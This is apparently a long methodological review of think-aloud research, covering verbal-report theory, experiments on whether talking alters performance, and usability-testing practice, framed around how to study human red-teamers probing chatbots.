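During the task, the researcher speaks only when the participant falls silent, and says only "keep on talking". This is hard for a researcher who knows the subject and can see the participant going wrong. In *Testing that Makes You Think*, a study that developed a science test for clinical learners, the facilitator waited for ten seconds of silence before giving a fixed reminder. She also told participants that she was not an expert in the subject, so that they would worry less about being judged. A well-known jailbreaker would therefore be a poor choice of researcher to sit beside a red-teamer.

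Researchers who test websites and other products commonly follow looser rules.

### Do people know why they did it?

Before the 1980 article, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't report what caused their behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

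In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to steer later answers. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known brand or their mother used it.

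Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain themselves often pick a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, instead of consulting a memory. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague asked people to assess a job applicant and then say how details such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee had affected their judgements. Other people, who had never seen the application, guessed the effects from a brief description. The guesses matched the reports closely, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For three of the four judgements, including how much people liked the applicant, the reports had little or no relation to the real effects. Critics who reanalysed the experiment found evidence that people did have access to their own reasons.

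Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the findings but disputed what they showed about thinking aloud. People in these studies gave their accounts afterwards, often after a delay. Many of the questions included enough background for people to answer sensibly without remembering anything. Others required information that memory couldn't contain. For example, someone who took part in only one version of an experiment can't remember how the other version would have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson had also granted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached, all of which are held in short-term memory. For accounts given afterwards, Ericsson and Simon favoured questions about particular occasions, like those Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked dataset makers.

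Delay can't explain the stocking result, because the interviewer asked as soon as the shopper had chosen. The model's explanation is that shoppers never attended to position as a reason, so they had nothing to report. But that means no instruction can get a cause onto the recording if it never enters attention, however neutral the wording or prompt the timing. Nisbett and Wilson conceded in turn that people might do better if somebody interrupted them in mid-thought or coached them to watch for the process, so the two sides were by then not far apart.

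So if the red-teamer asks about the number of letters because she did a crossword at breakfast, she can truthfully say "maybe it'll tell me the length" and never mention the crossword. The recording would show what she was thinking, but it wouldn't fully explain why she thought of it.

### Does putting a thought into words develop it?

The other objection is more fundamental, because it concerns the talking itself. Peter Smagorinsky, a researcher at the University of Georgia, raised it in a 1998 article, *Thinking and Speech and Protocol Analysis*. He worked in a tradition, begun by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, which holds that people think with tools from their culture, above all language. On this view, speaking helps form a thought as well as express it. It takes the thought to what Smagorinsky called "a new level of articulation", so the speaker no longer has quite the same thought.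 He also doubted that the evidence for harmless thinking aloud was strong enough.

Ericsson and Simon replied that Smagorinsky was right about explaining but wrong about thinking aloud. They used Vygotsky's own distinction between inner speech, which is abbreviated and makes sense only to the thinker, and social speech, which has to make sense to someone else. Explaining a thought to another person means expanding it, putting it in order and checking that the listener can follow. This brings in extra thoughts and often improves performance. Saying "carry the 2" while doing arithmetic involves none of this. They said Smagorinsky's examples of speech altering thought were social speech, and therefore Level 3. They also complained that he had passed over about 30 newer studies in their 1993 edition.

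Smagorinsky (2006), in the mailing-list thread *Situated cognition vs. Socio-cultural theory*, recalled Ericsson and Simon's reply as surprisingly defensive, given how hard he had tried to honour their ideas. The reply does rely on the escape route described earlier, since any speech that visibly changes thinking can be classified as Level 3. The argument is sound if people can keep to inner speech with a researcher in the room. Ericsson and Simon themselves insist on practice because, they warn, the expectation of having to explain is deeply ingrained, especially in students.

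Red-teamers may find it even harder. Van Someren and colleagues consider thinking aloud unsuited to the ordinary form of tasks that consist of talking to someone, such as psychotherapy or air traffic control. A red-teamer types, so she can speak while she works. But she spends the session writing sentences meant to influence whoever reads them, and she has to drop that habit each time she speaks.

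## What do experiments show about talking and performance?

On average, people who think aloud work more slowly than people who stay silent but do about as well. Fox, Ericsson and Best found this in a 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled 94 studies comparing people who talked during a task with people who did the same task in silence. Among people who simply said what was on their minds, the average correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

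People who had to supply extra information, such as reasons, did better than the silent groups, according to Double and Birney's *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), a review of how people react to questions about their own thinking. Hertzum and Holmegaard's *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (2013) reports that 47 of the studies, with 1,995 participants, used plain thinking aloud, and 27, with 875 participants, also asked for explanations.

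Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this pattern, since only explaining should bring new thoughts into attention. (Ericsson had a hand in both the theory and the meta-analysis, which is worth knowing but doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.)

Even improved performance is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how red-teamers normally work. Explaining can also change what people choose. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite work by Wilson and Schooler suggesting that people who have to give reasons look for the option they can best defend rather than the best option.

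The average for plain thinking aloud depends on the quality of the underlying studies, and many researchers who collected such data were studying something else. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) sorted 14 earlier studies by how seriously they had tested for an effect of talking. In four of the seven serious tests, talkers were slower or completed fewer problems. The other seven studies were incidental checks, typically with fewer people and fewer problems, and found no effect. Russo and colleagues also worried that researchers who found talking disruptive would abandon the topic without publishing.

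The 2011 meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues is much larger, but it includes a related complaint. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, quote them as saying that few studies with a talking group and a silent group were designed to test whether talking matters.

### Gambles, sums and shapes

An average near zero can also come from effects that cancel out. Russo and colleagues found a clear case of this when they gave 24 students four kinds of problem over several two-hour sessions. Each student did one kind while thinking aloud, another in silence, and the other two in silence with a report after each problem.

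The anagrams were five-letter jumbles such as GORRI, which makes "rigor". In the addition problems, students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, column by column. Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test, show a grid of shapes with one missing, and the student picks the shape that completes the pattern. In the gambles, students chose the bet with the higher expected payoff. One bet might offer a 32% chance of $6.90 and the other a 54% chance of $4.30. It takes two tedious multiplications to find that the first is worth about $2.21 and the second about $2.32.

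| Task | Effect on accuracy that the theory led people to expect | Change in accuracy when talking | Typical time on correct answers, silent and talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | None | Not significant | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Gambles | None | Up 20 points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Mental addition | Possible harm | Down 14 points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Possible harm | Not significant | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

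Ericsson and Simon's theory had allowed for worse performance on mental addition, because students had to keep partial sums in mind. But it doesn't explain why talking improved choices between gambles, where the numbers are already in words. Talking did no detectable harm on Raven's matrices, although that task looked risky because students had to translate shapes into speech. Russo and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet tell from the theory alone which tasks were safe to narrate, and they recommended checking against a silent group.

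Talkers and silent students did not differ significantly in accuracy over all four tasks combined, but that average masks both the gain and the loss on individual tasks.

Russo and colleagues suggest that talking helped with the gambles because students worked harder when somebody was listening. Students may have been less comfortable skipping the multiplication and picking whichever bet looked better when they had to do so aloud in front of an experimenter. Hearing their own partial results may also have helped them remember those results. Russo and colleagues proposed both explanations after the fact and called them speculative.

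The exact figures of 20 and 14 points are also uncertain. Each accuracy rate came from 270 problems but only six students, so every comparison was between six people who talked and six who stayed silent. The analysis adjusted for each student's general ability, but it couldn't fully adjust for a student being especially good at multiplication. Two or three such students in the talking group would have noticeably changed the results.

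The students who worked in silence and reported only after each problem also changed in accuracy, mostly in the same direction as those who talked while working. Expecting to explain their work seems to have been enough to change how they did it. In a comparison group, a red-teamer who works silently but expects an interview about every attack may therefore be a poor substitute for one who expects no questions.

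### Who is talking

Thinking aloud did not change the scores of Russo's students on Raven's matrices, but it raised those of older adults in two experiments by Neil Charness and Fox, who later led the meta-analysis. The first experiment tested 30 younger and 31 older adults, and only the older ones scored higher when they thought aloud. In the second, another 30 older adults, with an average age of 73, also scored higher. The gains were 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations, according to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *Thinking Aloud Can Make You Smarter*. Gains of that size would move an average scorer into roughly the top quarter or fifth.

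Nobody had asked these people to explain anything. Double and Birney report that the gain averaged 11 IQ points and that talking made no difference to the other tasks, which included mental multiplication. Fox and Charness tested their idea that talking might help older adults shut out irrelevant information, and found no support for it. This effect of plain thinking aloud appeared in two experiments, so it is better established than the gambles result. However, it appeared in only one age group and on one kind of task, and its cause is unknown.

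Hertzum and Holmegaard cite a study by Karbach and Kray in which the effect of talking also depended on children's age. Talking helped five-year-olds switch between tasks but did not help nine-year-olds.

Effects can even be opposite among people of the same age. Double and Birney had older adults do Raven's matrices and rate their confidence after each answer. The ratings raised the scores of people who already trusted their own reasoning and lowered the scores of people who didn't, even after the researchers controlled for ability. Rating confidence differs from thinking aloud, but studies of red-teaming often ask for both. The students in the Korean study of stereotypes, for example, rated how harmful each reply was as they went along. A confident professional and a nervous volunteer might react to such questions quite differently, and the group average would then not predict how either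 reacts.

### Thoughts that don't come in words

Describing something in words can impair non-verbal thinking about it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In the best-known example, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found in 1990 that people who had described a face they had seen were worse at recognising it later than people who hadn't described it. A description like "brown hair, thin lips" fits thousands of people, and attending to it seems to distract from the details that would identify one of them.

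Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks argued in 1993 that something similar happens with insight problems, which people tend to solve suddenly, after dropping a mistaken assumption. If they are right, narration may also hinder red-teamers, who can find a good attack in the same way.

Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty tested the idea in 2010 with verbal and spatial problems, some of which required insight. Thinking aloud harmed performance on insight problems no more than on the others, which counts against the 1993 claim. But Hertzum and Holmegaard note that people who talked solved fewer of the spatial problems than people who stayed silent, while the verbal problems showed no such loss. This is hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Simon's expectation that putting images into words would only slow people down.

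Ericsson (2002) responded to the overshadowing research in general by arguing that requiring people to produce a description causes the harm, and that letting them voice their thoughts freely avoids it. This is a good answer to the face experiments, where researchers asked for descriptions, but it's less convincing for the spatial problems. However, Fox and colleagues found no average effect of plain thinking aloud in their meta-analysis, even after they accounted for whether a task was mainly visual.

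Ali and Peebles tried to settle the matter with a task that should have been easy to talk about. They showed 60 psychology students six line graphs, each relating three variables. One graph showed how maize yield depended on nitrogen level and planting density. A student who said that yield rose only when nitrogen was high and planting was dense had understood the graph, while one who never mentioned yield had not.

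Ali and Peebles had 60 students interpret graphs, in four groups of 15. One group thought aloud with an experimenter present, one thought aloud alone, one thought aloud and then summarised what they had understood, and one studied each graph in silence before saying what it showed. Ali and Peebles then ranked all 60 students by how many graphs they had interpreted correctly, with higher ranks for more correct graphs. The silent group's average rank was 40.8, and the three talking groups' averages were between 24.6 and 29.6.

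The silent students had an advantage in the scoring because they could sort out their ideas before anybody heard them. To address this objection, the experiment included students who gave a summary as well as thinking aloud, and they did not do significantly better than those who only thought aloud. This weakens the objection, but with 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from summarising. The small groups also gave Ali and Peebles little basis for ruling out the experimenter's presence as an influence. They themselves cite a study by de Vet and de Dreu in which thinking aloud in groups made people less creative, particularly those who were sensitive to what others thought of them.

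Red-teaming a chatbot is mostly verbal, so the spatial findings may matter little. They are more relevant to attacks that use images and to an experienced red-teamer's intuitions about a reply, which she may act on long before she can describe them.

### Breaking a code aloud

In the closest laboratory analogue to red-teaming, Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people, mostly students at a technical university, play a code-breaking game. The computer chose a four-digit code using only the digits 1 to 6, which allows 1,296 possibilities, and the player had up to eight guesses. After each guess, the screen showed how many digits were correct and in the right place, how many were correct but misplaced, and how many were wrong, without showing which ones.

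Suppose the code is 2361 and the player guesses 2316. She learns that two digits are in the right place and two are misplaced. She now knows all four digits but not which two to swap, which leaves six possible codes. Like a red-teamer, she tries something, reads the response, revises her idea of what produced it and tries again.

Half the players thought aloud. Hertzum and Holmegaard gave them Ericsson and Simon's instructions and said "keep talking" only after 30 seconds of silence. The other half received no instruction about talking. Each player tried to solve 24 codes, half of them with a limit of 25 seconds per guess. In three-quarters of the games, a signal (a sound, a white square or both) interrupted the player every 15 to 25 seconds to match a shape or a colour.

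In the games without interruptions, talkers solved 63% of the codes and the others solved 50%. On the codes they solved, talkers averaged 108 seconds and the others 74. Neither difference was statistically significant. For the solution rates, the probability of a gap at least that large if talking had no effect (the *p*-value) was about 0.2. For the times it was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

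Talking could have had no effect or a large one, because the groups had only 16 people each and individuals varied a great deal. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from talkers solving about 6 percentage points fewer codes to talkers solving 32 points more. For time, the interval runs from no slowdown to a slowdown of about 70 seconds, which would nearly double the time a silent player needed.

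The times cover only solved codes. If talking helped people solve some difficult codes they would otherwise have failed, those slow solutions would raise the talkers' average time even if talking slowed nobody down.

The significant effects of talking appeared when participants were interrupted. With the white square alone, talkers again solved 63% of the codes, while the others solved 39%. Talkers also took longer to deal with an interruption (3.7 seconds against 3.4), perhaps because they were more absorbed in the code or needed longer to put it aside. Hertzum and Holmegaard couldn't explain all their findings with a single account, and they tested so many combinations of measures and conditions that chance probably produced some of the pattern. Time pressure did not significantly change the effect of talking, though many people would expect it to make talking more disruptive.

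Red-teaming differs from the code-breaking game in ways that weaken the analogy. The code never changes during a game and the feedback is always exact, so a careful player can eliminate possibilities for certain. A language model can refuse a message once and answer it the next time, and its replies are much harder to interpret. The game also has only 1,296 possible codes, while a red-teamer has no such list to work through. The most important difference is that a code-breaker thinks in digits and talks in words, while a red-teamer's attack is itself made of words. Talking might affect a red-teamer either more or less than it affects a code-breaker, and experiments with the game can't show which.

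### Small studies that find nothing

Finding "no significant difference" between two groups does not show that they performed the same, though researchers often read it that way. In a study by Dickson, McLennan and Omodei, described by Hertzum and Holmegaard, people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who stayed silent. Those who only thought aloud scored in between, and did not differ significantly from either group. They can't have performed the same as both, because the other two groups differed from each other.

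*Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* (2025) is a recent example of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no effect. It compares two separate studies, one of which used thinking aloud, and concludes that thinking aloud did not affect performance. On the questions common to both, the average score was 54% in the first study and 58% in the second (*p* = 0.458). Those figures are compatible with a true gap of roughly 15 points in favour of the second study or 7 points in favour of the first. Because the participants came from separate studies, other differences between the groups could also have masked an effect of talking.

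Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, had a stronger design because they randomly assigned people to talk or not. Their ten-question test measured whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people want to say first, but the answer is second.

Byrd and colleagues recruited 99 people on a university campus, one short of their target, before the pandemic stopped recruitment. They detected no effect of talking on the number of right answers or on the number of tempting wrong ones. But with about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.4 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed an effect that many researchers would care about. They had predicted that talking would "not significantly hinder" performance, and a small study can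 confirm that prediction even if talking does hinder performance.

Another feature of the design may have hidden an effect. After every answer, all participants had to say whether the tempting wrong answer had crossed their mind. Someone who has faced that question three times will probably start looking for the trap, whether or not they are thinking aloud. If talking normally makes people more reflective, the question was prompting the silent group to reflect too.

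Byrd and colleagues then tested 102 more people online, but all of them thought aloud, so this second study can't show whether talking affects performance. In 17% of the online recordings and 27% of those on campus, people mentioned having seen at least one of the questions before, and they scored about one standard deviation higher than the others. Red-teamers who have already seen a published attack could distort a comparison in the same way if one group had more of them.

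*I see an IC* (Walendy, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports a small test from the security field, in which 41 people worked on puzzles that simulated hardware reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a chip does from its circuits. Players looked at a circuit diagram and set three switches to light the bulbs without triggering a danger sign. If they got it wrong, the program showed where the current had flowed and let them try again. In some circuits, an ink blot hid what one component did, much like a defence whose workings a red-teamer can't see.

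Twenty people thought aloud during the puzzles, and 21 worked in silence and talked afterwards over a replay. The researchers reported no significant difference in how long people took, how many attempts they needed or how many unnecessary switch clicks they made, but acknowledged that a sample of this size could miss real effects. Expecting to explain their thinking afterwards may also have affected the silent group, since in Russo's experiment the expectation of reporting was enough to change how people worked.

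### The largest recent comparison

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 700 people online for *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. Participants played the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For example, one solution for 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 2 × (3 + 4 + 5). Each person got ten problems and up to three minutes for each. The researchers assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to a group that wasn't asked to talk.

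On the same problems, the silent group solved 53% and the talkers 49%, a difference just short of significance (*p* = 0.067). Talkers took an average of 125.1 seconds per problem, against 117.7 for the silent group, which was a clearly significant difference. This slowdown agrees with the meta-analysis, but at about 6% it is small compared with the one Hertzum and Holmegaard observed.

The 60 people in the silent group worked on only three of the 20 sets of problems, and at most 96 of the 640 talkers had those sets. The comparison is therefore less lopsided, but also less precise, than the totals suggest.

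Two features of the study make the lower success rate hard to interpret. Participants had only three minutes, so talking could have lowered the rate by a few points just by slowing people down, without changing how they thought. Wurgaft and colleagues also discarded 1,453 of the talkers' 6,400 trials, mostly because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the game. This was reasonable for studying what people said, but they couldn't remove the equivalent people from the silent group. If the people who went quiet were the ones who found talking most disruptive, the results from the remaining talkers would understate the disruption.

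The online procedure also differed slightly from the classic one. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether participants were talking enough and told quiet ones to say more. After each problem, participants rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and those who gave low ratings got another reminder. Any slowdown is therefore an effect of the whole procedure, including the reminders.

### The same score by a different method

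Russo and colleagues pointed out that talking could change how people do a task while leaving their accuracy and speed about the same, so equal scores would not prove that talkers and silent people had worked in the same way. The ideal check would compare complete records of thinking from both groups, but no such record exists for silent people. Researchers have to rely on traces such as eye movements or the moves a person makes in a puzzle.

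Those traces sometimes suggest a change. Russo and colleagues mention an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which thinking aloud altered how people went about choosing. In the code-breaking game, uninterrupted talkers fixed their gaze on about 5% fewer points per second. Hertzum and Holmegaard thought talkers might be working more systematically and have less need to look back at earlier guesses. Their other measures didn't support this, because talkers' guesses were no quicker and ruled out no more possible codes. The difference in gaze may reflect a real change in method or just noise.

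Wurgaft and colleagues found that the same problems were hard for people who talked and people who stayed silent. Success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.79 between the two groups, nearly as high as the 0.83 between two random groups of talkers. This is a better check for a change in method than comparing overall scores, because a new method might make some problems easier and others harder.

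Still, some problems are hard whatever method a person uses. Talkers solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the rest, and nearly half of those who failed a division problem never mentioned trying to divide. Silent players who also overlooked division would struggle with the same problems even if they searched for solutions in a different order, so the correlation would stay high and would not reveal the difference in their searches.

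With a chatbot, groups with the same score could differ much more in method, because a red-teamer can succeed in so many ways. If ten people attacked the secret-word chatbot in silence and ten others narrated, each group might get the word out six times. But the silent group could have used six unrelated ideas, while the narrators all relied on one that was easy to explain. The developer would then have six weaknesses to fix from the silent group and only one from the narrators.

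## What has usability testing learned from recording what people say and do?

In a usability test, someone tries to complete set tasks with a website or other product while an evaluator looks for obstacles. Clayton Lewis introduced thinking aloud to these tests in 1982. Evaluators have since found that listening to users helps them understand what they see on the screen, and that asking users for explanations can change what those users do.

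A typical recording combines a video of the screen with the user's voice. Van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens (2003), in *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols*, recorded 40 students searching the online catalogue of an Amsterdam university library that none of them had used before. One of the seven tasks was to find out how many Dutch publications the library held on Shakespeare. Half the students thought aloud as they searched, while the other half worked in silence, then watched the video and commented on it.

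The researchers noted each student's path through the catalogue and marked departures from the best one as problems. They also searched the transcripts for signs of doubt, confusion or annoyance. If a student opens the right menu while muttering that she has no idea what "truncation" means, the evaluator can detect the problem only from what she says.

Recordings of what people say and what they do help explain each other. Ericsson and Simon conceded that people thinking aloud leave out much of what a listener needs. For example, an evaluator can make little sense of "No, not that one" without seeing where the cursor was.

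### Why evaluators ask for reasons

Under the classic rules, the evaluator says only "keep talking", but many evaluators say much more. Boren and Ramey (2000), in *Thinking aloud*, reported that practitioners were asking users to clarify and reflect on their remarks, apparently on purpose. Nearly a decade earlier, Wright and Monk had tried to compare strict and liberal versions of the method. According to van den Haak and colleagues, the experiment failed because none of the evaluators in the strict group followed the rules.

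Boren and Ramey thought the classic rules suited psychologists, who want to study thought without disturbing it, better than usability testers, who want to improve a product. Testers also have to handle crashes, unfinished prototypes and users who misread the task, and Ericsson and Simon gave no advice on these. Boren and Ramey instead drew on theories of speech, which treat talk as addressed to a listener. They proposed that the tester listen attentively, say "mm-hm" now and then, and ask brief follow-up questions that introduce no new ideas.

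This is looser than the classic method but much stricter than the practice they had observed. They accepted that an important question might justify an interruption, if the evaluator was willing to lose less important findings later in the session.

*Talking About Thinking Aloud* (O'Brien and Wilson, 2023) cites a 2012 survey of 207 practitioners in which about 70% said they used an interactive style at least some of the time. It also cites a study of 12 interactive sessions, in which evaluators spoke one word for every five to seven from the user.

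To find out why, O'Brien and Wilson interviewed nine practitioners in the UK. The practitioners' main reason was that they wanted to know what caused users' reactions. When a user clicks a link and says "oooh", she has clearly met something unexpected, but the evaluator still doesn't know what the user expected. Most of the nine counted questions about expectations among their most useful. They asked these questions before the next page appeared, because people who have seen the page tend to believe they expected it.

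Evaluators also intervene for practical reasons. Suitable users are hard to recruit, so evaluators steer them towards the features the design team is worried about. Some evaluators interrupt to slow down users who click too fast to follow. One thought sitting in silence made the evaluator seem like a "creepy, weird, passive observer".

The practitioners knew that their questions affected behaviour, and they tried to limit the effect. Some waited for a natural break before asking. One wanted a user to notice a button labelled "Print", and asked how she would keep a copy to avoid using the word on the button. Another recorded success with prompting separately from success without it. But several were relaxed about the remaining distortion because they thought tests were artificial anyway, since people persist in a laboratory with tasks they would abandon at home.

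Molich (2024), a veteran usability consultant, replied in *Letter to the Editors of JUX* that nine people from one country were too few to generalise from. He added that a badly run usability test often still finds real problems, so evaluators who distort their tests may never realise they are doing so. He preferred "shut up and observe" to "stop and probe" because probing brings in users' opinions and the evaluator's unintended hints.

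Molich's point about missing feedback is hard to rebut, because an evaluator who has always asked questions has never seen what the same user would have done without them. The argument that tests are artificial anyway is weaker, since an evaluator can still make a session more artificial.

### What the questions change

Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen (2009), in *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, compared how people used websites while silent, while thinking aloud in the classic way, and while thinking aloud in a relaxed way that also invited reasons and opinions. Classic thinking aloud made tasks take longer but otherwise had little or no effect. Relaxed thinking aloud also made tasks take longer. People's gaze ranged more widely over the page, and they scrolled more, moved between pages more and found the work more mentally demanding.

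The experiment had only eight participants, so it can't establish that classic talk is harmless. It is better evidence about relaxed talk, because the changes there were large enough to detect in so small a group. A later experiment by Alhadreti and Mayhew, which O'Brien and Wilson describe, also found that users clicked more, opened more pages and took longer when the evaluator intervened.

Olmsted-Hawala, Murphy and colleagues (2010) ran a larger comparison at the US Census Bureau. They randomly assigned 80 people to one of four conditions for a test of an information-rich website:

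| Condition | What the evaluator could say |
|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing, and the user didn't talk either |
| Traditional | "Keep talking" |
| Speech communication | "Keep talking", plus "mm-hm" or "uh-huh" |
| Coaching | Questions, encouragement and hints |

The coaching group completed tasks more accurately than any other group and was more satisfied with the website. The three groups that talked did not differ significantly in how long they took. In *Think aloud protocol can influence results of usability testing* (Murphy and Olmsted-Hawala, 2013), two of the researchers warned that coaching makes a website look easier to use than it is. They recommended only the traditional and speech-communication methods for measuring how accurately people complete tasks on their own. They also asked evaluators to report which method they had used, which most evaluators don't do.

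The coaching condition combined a request for a reason ("Can you explain why you clicked on that link?"), praise ("You're doing great") and a question that very nearly gives the answer away ("Did you notice that link up here?"). The experiment can't show which of these raised accuracy, so it is poor evidence that asking "why?" helps by itself. It does show how much an evaluator can contribute to a performance that appears to be the user's own. Someone sitting beside a red-teamer could contribute in the same way by asking whether she had thought of trying a role-play.

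In his essay *Usability Testing*, Hertzum describes a trade-off between classic and relaxed thinking aloud. Classic talk may leave behaviour unchanged but add little to what an evaluator can see, while relaxed talk adds more but changes behaviour. As evidence that relaxed talk is useful, he cites *What do thinking-aloud participants say* (Hertzum, Borlund and Kristoffersen, 2015), which found that 38–44% of remarks in relaxed sessions were of medium or high relevance to identifying problems.

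### Problems seen and problems heard

*Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) collected five studies that recorded how evaluators had found each problem. Van den Haak and colleagues ran four of them. The fifth, *Rethinking Thinking Aloud* (Alhadreti and Mayhew, 2018), had students use a university library's website. The table gives the average number of problems per user, with people who talked during the task on the left of each cell and people who worked in silence and talked afterwards on the right.

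| Study | Seen only | Heard only | Seen and heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Haak and colleagues, 2003 | 6.7 / 4.0 | 0.5 / 4.5 | 6.7 / 5.1 |
| Van den Haak, further study A | 5.5 / 3.1 | 1.7 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 3.4 |
| Van den Haak, further study B | 1.8 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 3.9 / 2.1 |
| Van den Haak, further study C | 6.3 / 7.2 | 1.9 / 2.5 | 4.9 / 6.6 |
| Alhadreti and Mayhew | 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.7 / 1.0 | 5.6 / 4.1 |

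When users talked during the task, evaluators found about 11 problems per user on average across the five studies. They found about four of these by watching alone, fewer than two by listening alone, and nearly five by doing both. When users talked afterwards, evaluators found about the same total, including three problems by listening alone. Results varied so much across the studies that Hertzum considered the difference between the two methods inconclusive.

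In the 2003 study, students who talked while searching revealed an average of only half a problem each that the researchers couldn't see. Compared with students who searched in silence, they also had nearly three more problems each that the researchers detected only by watching. Van den Haak and colleagues concluded that thinking aloud had caused more problems than it had revealed, probably because the students were doing two jobs at once.

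This complicates a more favourable result in MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*. The company's evaluators watched 153 videos and found 36–50% more problems when users thought aloud than when they worked in silence. Speech probably revealed problems the evaluators would otherwise have missed. But if talking also makes people stumble, some of the extra problems wouldn't have occurred in silence, and the count doesn't distinguish these from the problems that speech revealed.

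The small number of problems that evaluators found only through speech is also a poor guide to red-teaming, where speech probably has more to add. The researchers could see a wrong turn in the library catalogue because they knew the correct route. Nobody knows the best route to a jailbreak, and a message that draws a refusal may be a mistake or a deliberate test.

### Talking during the task or after it

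If talking during a task can disturb it, researchers can instead ask people to talk after they finish. Hertzum found 29 studies that had tried both methods, with 42 comparisons in total.

Sixteen of the comparisons, with 520 users, reported how many tasks people completed successfully. Those who talked afterwards had a success rate about 4% higher in relative terms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 15% higher, so the two methods did not differ reliably. In nine comparisons with 270 users, talking during the task lengthened it by 0.43 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.64. The average slowdown ranged from about 4% to 22%.

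Hertzum takes the similar success rates as some reassurance even about relaxed talk, since several of the studies used it. But the individual results differ in direction. In one comparison, young adults succeeded at 75% of tasks when they talked during them and 62% when they talked afterwards. In a test of the BBC's website, the figures were 46% and 58%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance may explain both, but opposite effects could also be cancelling out, as they did in Russo and colleagues' experiment.

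The two library studies disagree in the same way. In van den Haak's 2003 study, students who talked while searching completed an average of 2.6 of the seven tasks, against 3.3 for those who searched in silence. Alhadreti and Mayhew also set seven tasks, but their talkers completed 4.9 and their silent group 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. They suggest the results differ because they matched their groups more carefully. But van den Haak's groups did not differ in age, gender or experience with catalogues, so this may not be the reason.

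Harder tasks are another possible explanation, since students in the 2003 study failed most of their tasks. But in one of van den Haak's further studies, people completed only about a third of the tasks whether or not they talked (32% against 34%).

Users' own reports do little to settle whether talking changes how they work. In the 2003 study, those who had talked while searching didn't feel that it had disrupted their work. The silent group reported departing slightly more from their normal way of working, possibly because they filled in the questionnaire after watching themselves on video. A red-teamer's report that talking didn't change her attacks would therefore be weak evidence.

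### What people say at each time

People who talk after a task seem to explain more than people who talk during it. In the four studies that Hertzum could pool, with 90 users in total, explanations and descriptions of problems made up a larger share of the remarks made afterwards, by 1.27 standard deviations. But the confidence interval runs from −1.31 to 3.85, so he calls the conclusion only probable. Two small studies found large differences, such as 44% of remarks against 14%, and the other two found almost none.

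All four studies said they used classic thinking aloud, which isn't supposed to produce explanations. Yet even during the task, these remarks made up between 14% and 34% of what people said. Willis and McDonald, whom Hertzum cites, suggest that users reflect more than usual because they know the purpose is to assess the product. Red-teamers also know that somebody wants to learn from their work, so a neutral instruction may not stop them from explaining themselves. (The category also covers complaints that something is confusing, so it overstates how often people gave reasons for their own actions.)

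*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (Kuusela and Paul, 2000) found that people who talked while deciding revealed more of the steps in their decision, while people who talked afterwards said more about their final choice. The steps matter more for studying how red-teamers discover attacks. A red-teamer who has just got the secret word will probably say a lot about the message that worked and less about the four she considered before it.

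Schreurs, Vullers and colleagues (2025), in *Talk It Out*, found something similar with a demanding verbal test used to select students. Students who talked during the test explained their reasoning more clearly and in more depth than those who talked afterwards, whose accounts were shorter and more fragmented. Those who talked during the test also scored higher. With ten students divided between the two methods, this may reflect who was in each group, but talking may also have changed how they performed.

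Alhadreti and Mayhew also tried combining the methods, with 20 people who thought aloud during the tasks and then commented on a silent video of their session. Evaluators found 52 different problems in this group: 25 only while people worked, 22 at both stages, and five, all minor, only during the replay. The combined sessions took almost twice as long as sessions where people talked only during the tasks, and the recordings took over 50% longer to analyse.

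That adds little for a usability evaluator who has already seen users get stuck. A researcher might value the replay more if it explained known events, but counting new problems doesn't measure whether it does.

### How accurate are the later reports?

Researchers have checked people's accounts against eye tracking, which records where someone looked and in what order. Hertzum describes a study by Guan and colleagues in which users worked in silence and then described what they had done. The descriptions matched the eye-tracking record 88% of the time. Another 9% were misstatements, which inserted screen elements between those the user had looked at. The remaining 3% were fabrications about elements that did not appear in the record. McDonald and colleagues compared later reports with what users said during the task and found only 2.4% inaccuracies, such as forgetting.

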